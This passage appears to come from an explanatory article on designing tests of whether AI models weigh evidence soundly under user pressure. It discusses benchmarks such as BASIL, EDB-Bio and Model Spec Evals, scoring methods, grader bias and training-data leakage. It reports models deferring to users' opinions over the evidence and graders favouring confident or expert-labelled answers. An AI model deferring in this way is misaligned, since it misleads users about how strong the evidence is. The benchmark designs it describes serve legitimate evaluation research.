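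But the passage in that version is deliberately false, and CoPE-Bench still treats its answer as correct because the benchmark measures whether a model uses the material in its prompt. A model that rightly distrusted the passage would lose marks for stubbornness. That rule can't work for contested evidence, where the assistant's main task is to decide how far to believe the document. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) argues for adding items in which the prompt describes a source as unreliable and the model should reject the source's claims.

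### A scoring example with eight items

A hypothetical test shows how the choice of items can determine which of two assistants looks better. Each item concerns a different claim with a prior probability of 50 per cent. A strong study has a Bayes factor of 16 for or against the claim, so it should move the probability to 94 or 6 per cent. A compliant assistant always moves that far towards the user's belief, and a stubborn assistant always stays at 50 per cent.

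| What the user presents | User's belief | Warranted answer | Compliant assistant | Stubborn assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only an opinion | True | 50% | 94% | 50% |
| Agreement from a professor in an unrelated field | True | 50% | 94% | 50% |
| Only an opinion | False | 50% | 6% | 50% |
| A retracted paper against the claim | False | 50% | 6% | 50% |
| A strong study for the claim | True | 94% | 94% | 50% |
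| A strong study against the claim | False | 6% | 6% | 50% |
| A strong study against the claim | True | 6% | 94% | 50% |
| A strong study for the claim | False | 94% | 6% | 50% |

A test of resistance would use only the first four rows, and the stubborn assistant would pass all four while the compliant one passed none. A test of openness to evidence might use only the next two, in which the user agrees with the study, and only the compliant assistant would pass those. The last two rows, in which users misread or reject their own evidence, show that the compliant assistant was following the user, not the evidence.

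Over all eight items, the stubborn assistant scores four and the compliant assistant scores two, but only because half of the items require no change. With four more items in which the user and a strong study agree, the compliant assistant would lead six to four. Averaging the errors would be even less useful, because answers that are too high cancel answers that are too low, and both assistants would have an average error of zero.

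The Brier score avoids this cancellation by squaring the errors, and a lower score is better. If the warranted probabilities are correct, the expected score is 0.25 for the stubborn assistant, 0.44 for the compliant one and 0.15 for a perfect judge of evidence. Developers should still report the results for each kind of item, because they can't tell from a single score whether an assistant needs to become firmer or more flexible.

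### Matched items that change one thing at a time

To find out which details affect an assistant's judgement, a test-maker can write several versions of an item that differ in only one respect. Suppose an invented preregistered study reports that a memory course works (p < .05), and the claim had a 10 per cent probability before the study. If the course has an effect of d = 0.30, a study with 350 participants would detect it about 80 per cent of the time. If the course does nothing, a significant benefit would appear 2.5 per cent of the time. The Bayes factor is therefore 32, and the probability should rise to about 78 per cent. In a version with 68 participants, the factor is about 9 and the probability should rise to about 51 per cent.

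| What changes | Example | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the evidence | 68 participants instead of 350 | Fall from about 78% to 51% |
| Credentials | A famous professor instead of an unknown researcher | Change very little |
| Who presents it | The user pastes the study instead of a search tool finding it | Stay the same |
| The user's belief | The user doubts the course instead of hoping it works | Stay the same |

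Credentials may justify a small change, because an experienced researcher may be less likely to make an undetected error. But they shouldn't matter more than the number of participants.

Ma and colleagues tested whether it matters who presents the evidence by adding "I think" before the same reference note. All four models then corrected fewer of their errors, and Qwen3's correction rate fell from 53.7 to 40.0 per cent. A small drop would be reasonable, since the phrase might suggest that the user was paraphrasing from memory. Still, the result shows that a model can give in to a user's bare objection and also undervalue good evidence from the same user.

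The test needs true claims as well as false ones. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, attached real and invented citations to true and false claims and tested seven models. An invented citation reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate on false claims by 6.5 percentage points but raised it on true claims by 15 points, so the citation seems to have made the model more sceptical whether or not the claim was true. If the test had used only false claims, this would have looked like healthy suspicion. All seven models made the most errors on true claims with invented citations.

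The prestige of the journal made almost no difference in this experiment. A tester who only replaced a famous journal with an obscure one might therefore wrongly conclude that credentials have no effect, so the test should also include a version without any citation. Another model marked each reply in the experiment as right or wrong, and it may have counted some justified complaints about invented citations as errors.

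For real claims, the set should include anchoring, which deserves high confidence, along with ego depletion after brief tasks, which deserves little.

### How BASIL separates deference from updating

In *BASIL*, Katherine Atwell and colleagues separate sycophancy from warranted updating by comparing the effect of a user's opinion with the effect of the same opinion from someone else. They give a model some evidence and ask for the probability of an outcome under three conditions: no opinion, a named stranger who expects the outcome, and a user who expects it. The descriptive metric is the change in log-odds between conditions, and the change from the stranger condition to the user condition shows how much extra influence the user has.

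The normative metric compares the model's answer with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own figures. Suppose a model gives an outcome a prior of 30 per cent, and estimates that the evidence would appear 80 per cent of the time if the outcome will happen and 40 per cent if it won't. The Bayes factor is 2, so the model should answer 46 per cent. Suppose it answers 50 per cent when the prompt contains no opinion, 55 when it includes a stranger's opinion and 65 when it includes the user's. The odds with the user's opinion are then about 1.5 times the odds with the stranger's, and the user's opinion has increased the error from 4 percentage points to 19.

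The researchers used questions about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given culture. The table converts their average log-odds changes into multiples of the odds, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Effect of a stranger's opinion | Further effect when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | × 1.09 | × 1.07 |
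| GPT-4o mini | × 1.38 | × 1.08 |
| Phi-4 | × 1.20 | × 1.22 |
| Mistral 7B | × 1.30 | × 1.42 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | × 0.92 | × 1.87 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | × 0.96 | × 3.20 |

The user's opinion influenced every model more than a stranger's did. But GPT-4o mini shifted mostly in response to hearing an opinion from anyone, and without the stranger for comparison, its whole shift would have looked like sycophancy.

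Adding the user's opinion sometimes made the answers more consistent with Bayes' rule. It reduced GPT-4o mini's typical error by about 10 percentage points when the model had underreacted to the evidence, because it happened to push the model in the right direction, but increased the error by about 10 points when the model had already overreacted. The overall change was close to zero. Atwell and colleagues rightly don't count the improvement as good reasoning, since the same push would do harm whenever the user was wrong.

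They also trained the smallest Llama model to give answers more consistent with its own figures. One method, BayesSFT, used the model's most consistent answers as examples, and the other, BayesDPO, rewarded the more consistent of two answers. The total effect of a user's opinion fell from a factor of 3.2 to about 2.2 with BayesSFT and 2.0 with BayesDPO. However, a stranger's opinion had almost no effect before training and multiplied the odds by 1.9 after BayesSFT. Most of the gap between the user's influence and a stranger's disappeared, but partly because the model now deferred to strangers too.

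The normative metric leaves the opinion out of the Bayesian calculation, so any weight the model gives to an opinion counts as an error. This is reasonable when the opinion comes from a stranger known only by a first name. For a specialist's opinion, a tester would also need a Bayes factor for the opinion itself. The wording of the questions also affects the measured error. With no opinion in the prompt, GPT-4o mini's typical error was about 20 points when the researchers asked for a percentage and 42 points when they asked how often in ten attempts it would call the statement true.

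### How EDB-Bio tests the weighing of evidence

*BASIL* compares a model's figures with each other, while *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the results of real experiments. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 biological hypotheses of three kinds: that a drug changes a gene's activity in certain cancer cells, that certain cancer cells need a gene to grow, and that a genetic variant influences a trait. The researchers hide the result that would settle each hypothesis and reveal up to 16 related results one at a time. The model states the probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis.

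Half of the hypotheses are true, so the base-rate forecast is always 50 per cent. The last column of the table gives the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen true hypothesis above a false one.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 74% |
| Qwen3 before training | 0.334 | 66% |
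| Ibis0, trained to state a probability | 0.193 | 77% |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 82% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore tell stronger hypotheses from weaker ones, but their probabilities were no more accurate than a constant 50 per cent. This can happen because the Brier score depends on the probabilities themselves as well as their order. If half the hypotheses were true, a model that gave every true one 30 per cent and every false one 10 per cent would rank them perfectly and still score 0.25, the same as a constant 50 per cent.

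Both models' probabilities were generally too low, but low estimates may be sensible outside the test. Only about one result in ten is positive in the original drug and cell-growth data, and the researchers selected hypotheses to raise that share to half. Opus beat the constant forecast on the genetic hypotheses, with a score of 0.202, and those came from a catalogue of mostly positive findings. Part of the poor overall score may therefore come from a lack of information about how the researchers chose the hypotheses. Telling models to start at 50 per cent made their probabilities somewhat more accurate but their rankings worse.

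Igoe and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3, with *proper scoring rules*, which give a forecaster the best expected score for stating the probability it believes. One such rule is the Brier score, where lower is better. If a hypothesis has a 70 per cent chance of being true, answering 70 per cent gives an expected score of 0.21, while answering 50 per cent gives 0.25 and answering 100 per cent gives 0.30. The resulting Ibis0 models all beat the constant forecast on all three kinds of hypothesis.

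When the researchers left one kind of hypothesis out of the training, the classifier kept 70 per cent of its improvement on the drug hypotheses but only 26 per cent on the genetic ones. Its probabilities were still about the right size, but it had lost much of its ability to rank unfamiliar hypotheses. So training on biology might not help an assistant much with contested psychology.

EDB-Bio also measures each change of mind separately, in *decibans*. A deciban value is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor, so 10 decibans multiply the odds by 10, and 3 decibans roughly double them. A move from 20 to 50 per cent multiplies the odds by 4, or 6 decibans. Like any log-odds scale, decibans let testers compare a sceptic's updates with a believer's.

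The researchers then check whether the updates were the right size. They group updates that began from similar probabilities and compare the size of each update with how often the hypotheses proved true. The slope is 1 if 10-deciban updates correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds that a hypothesis is true. A slope below 1 means the model overreacts, and one above 1 means it underreacts.

Every model overreacted to some degree. Untrained Qwen3 had a slope of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning first, so when it multiplied the odds by 10, the results justified multiplying them by only about 1.35. The trained version, also answering without reasoning first, reached 0.89, and the two frontier models fell in between. The classifier had the best Brier score but a slope of only 0.41, so good final forecasts don't guarantee well-judged updates. Random variation in the stated probabilities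 makes the models that answer in words look somewhat more prone to overreact than they are.

In EDB-Bio, no user argues with the model, and the evidence comes as tidy summaries of data. To test the whole skill, researchers could present the same results while changing the speaker, as *BASIL* does, and add versions with and without impressive credentials.

### What counts as the right answer

A contested claim has no agreed answer to mark an assistant against. Researchers could instead ask the assistant how likely particular findings are to replicate, as in the Center for Open Science's contest, and wait for the results. This test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it needs large replications and many findings. Even if an assistant gives each of 100 findings a 30 per cent chance, anywhere from about 21 to 39 successful replications would be consistent with good calibration.

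This method hardly works for very improbable claims, such as claims of precognition. If 100 claims each have a 1 per cent chance of being true, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is. The results could not show whether the assistant should have said 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

A panel of experts could instead judge how strong each study is. The panel should include supporters and critics, as in the Transparent Psi Project, and give a range of Bayes factors rather than a verdict on the claim. Otherwise the test would reward an assistant for repeating the majority view, even when the majority is wrong, as it was about the cause of ulcers.

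Experts can also be wrong about individual pieces of evidence. Experienced bioinformaticians ranked the kinds of evidence in EDB-Bio by relevance. On the genetic hypotheses, every model gave other findings about the same variant more weight than the bioinformaticians did. Igoe and colleagues say either the models or the ranking could be wrong.

Evaluators can test an assistant's consistency without knowing outcomes or consulting experts. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) is based on the principle that a good reasoner can't predict the direction of their next change of mind, because someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. The score is the slope of a line relating the change in a model's confidence to its starting confidence. Zero is ideal, and a positive slope means that the model tends to move further towards whatever it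 already believed. With a slope of 0.1, two answers that started at 20 and 80 per cent would end up 66 points apart on average instead of 60.

Positive slopes were common when models forecast events, discussed contentious opinions and predicted whether a conference would accept a paper. Where the researchers could check the outcome, higher scores also went with less accurate answers. But a model that never updated its beliefs would have a slope of zero. Such a model could also do well on *BASIL*'s normative metric if it treated all evidence as equally likely whether a claim is true or false. Consistency tests can therefore reveal bad reasoning, but they can't show that a model gives evidence the right weight.

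The best test would combine these methods. It would use invented studies with known Bayes factors to check how much the assistant updates, replication outcomes to check its calibration, and expert ranges for real papers.

### OpenAI's Model Spec Evals and the problem of grading

Most users read explanations rather than bare probabilities, so someone also has to judge the wording. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI uses 596 short prompts to test 225 specific points in its Model Spec. Each prompt has a rubric, a short note on what would count as following the rule. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, then scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median is 6 or 7. Researchers reviewed every prompt and rubric and compared the grader's verdicts with human verdicts on sample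 replies.

The test covers a wide range of behaviour but averages fewer than three prompts per point. Guo and Wolfe say the prompts describe simple, everyday situations and don't try to trick the model. They also advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. GPT-5 Thinking, the grader, scored highest, at 89 per cent, which might be partly because it agrees with its own interpretation of the rules.

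Grading replies one at a time also misses inconsistencies between them. An answer that calls a study "promising but preliminary" may pass, even if the same assistant calls an equally strong study "weak" when the user doubts the claim. To catch this, a tester has to present matched versions of a prompt and compare the replies. An assistant can also pass after partly giving in to the user, for example by calling a claim with a 9 per cent chance of being true "an open question".

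Model graders often disagree with each other. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had three models judge whether replies followed OpenAI's Model Spec. Any two of them agreed about 70 per cent of the time. Agreement among the three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The scenarios forced models to choose between competing values, so graders would probably agree more often on simpler cases.

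Graders can also share the faults they are meant to detect. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as an expert's over answers labelled as an ordinary person's. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that graders of that period, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressing uncertainty. A grader with both biases might prefer a confident reply that praises the professor to a careful one that explains why the evidence is weak.

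Newer graders may do better, and testers can check by giving them the same answer with different labels and worded with different degrees of confidence. Testers can also reduce the need for judgement by asking the assistant for a probability at the end and scoring it with arithmetic. The grader then only has to answer simple questions, such as whether the reply mentioned the failed replication.

### Leakage from training data

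Bem's experiments and the discovery of *Helicobacter pylori* make poor test items, because a model's training data probably included how each case turned out, so it can give the right answer without weighing the evidence. Invented studies avoid this problem, but testers can't use them to check whether an assistant finds a retraction or a failed replication. For that, they need papers and results published after the model's training ended. Testers can also change a detail in a real paper, such as the number of participants, and see whether the assistant's answer changes.

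Testers should also ask each question without the evidence. Before it was given any evidence, the Ibis0 classifier assigned an average probability of 73 per cent to the correct answer on the genetic questions, so its final accuracy on those questions was a poor measure of how well it used the evidence. Igoe and colleagues found that 53 per cent of the hidden results in the genetic test had appeared as evidence in the training or validation material, compared with 0.6 per cent for the drug hypotheses.

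They then removed the overlapping questions, and the Ibis0 models' overall Brier scores changed by at most 0.005. Models that had never trained on EDB-Bio also did better on those questions, so most of the difference came from the questions being easier. Outside researchers can't run the same check on a commercial model whose training data is secret, which is a good reason to keep some test items unpublished and replace them regularly.

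### Long conversations

Most of these tests last only one or two turns, so they can miss small errors that add up over a longer conversation. Suppose an assistant gives a claim a 10 per cent probability and multiplies the odds by 1.2 each time the user repeats it. After one repetition the probability is about 12 per cent, a change a tester could easily dismiss as noise. After ten it is about 41 per cent, though the user has offered no new evidence.

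To measure this drift, testers can present the same evidence in one message and again over 20 turns filled with repetition, compliments and irrelevant detail. The final probability should be the same. Testers should also change the order of the evidence, since the Ibis0 classifier gave slightly more weight to whatever came first.

Some of the long conversations should end with the user presenting a strong new study, to test whether an assistant that has spent 19 turns rejecting bad arguments can still recognise a good one. He, Xu and colleagues found that methods that help a model resist pressure don't necessarily work when the prompt also contains evidence.
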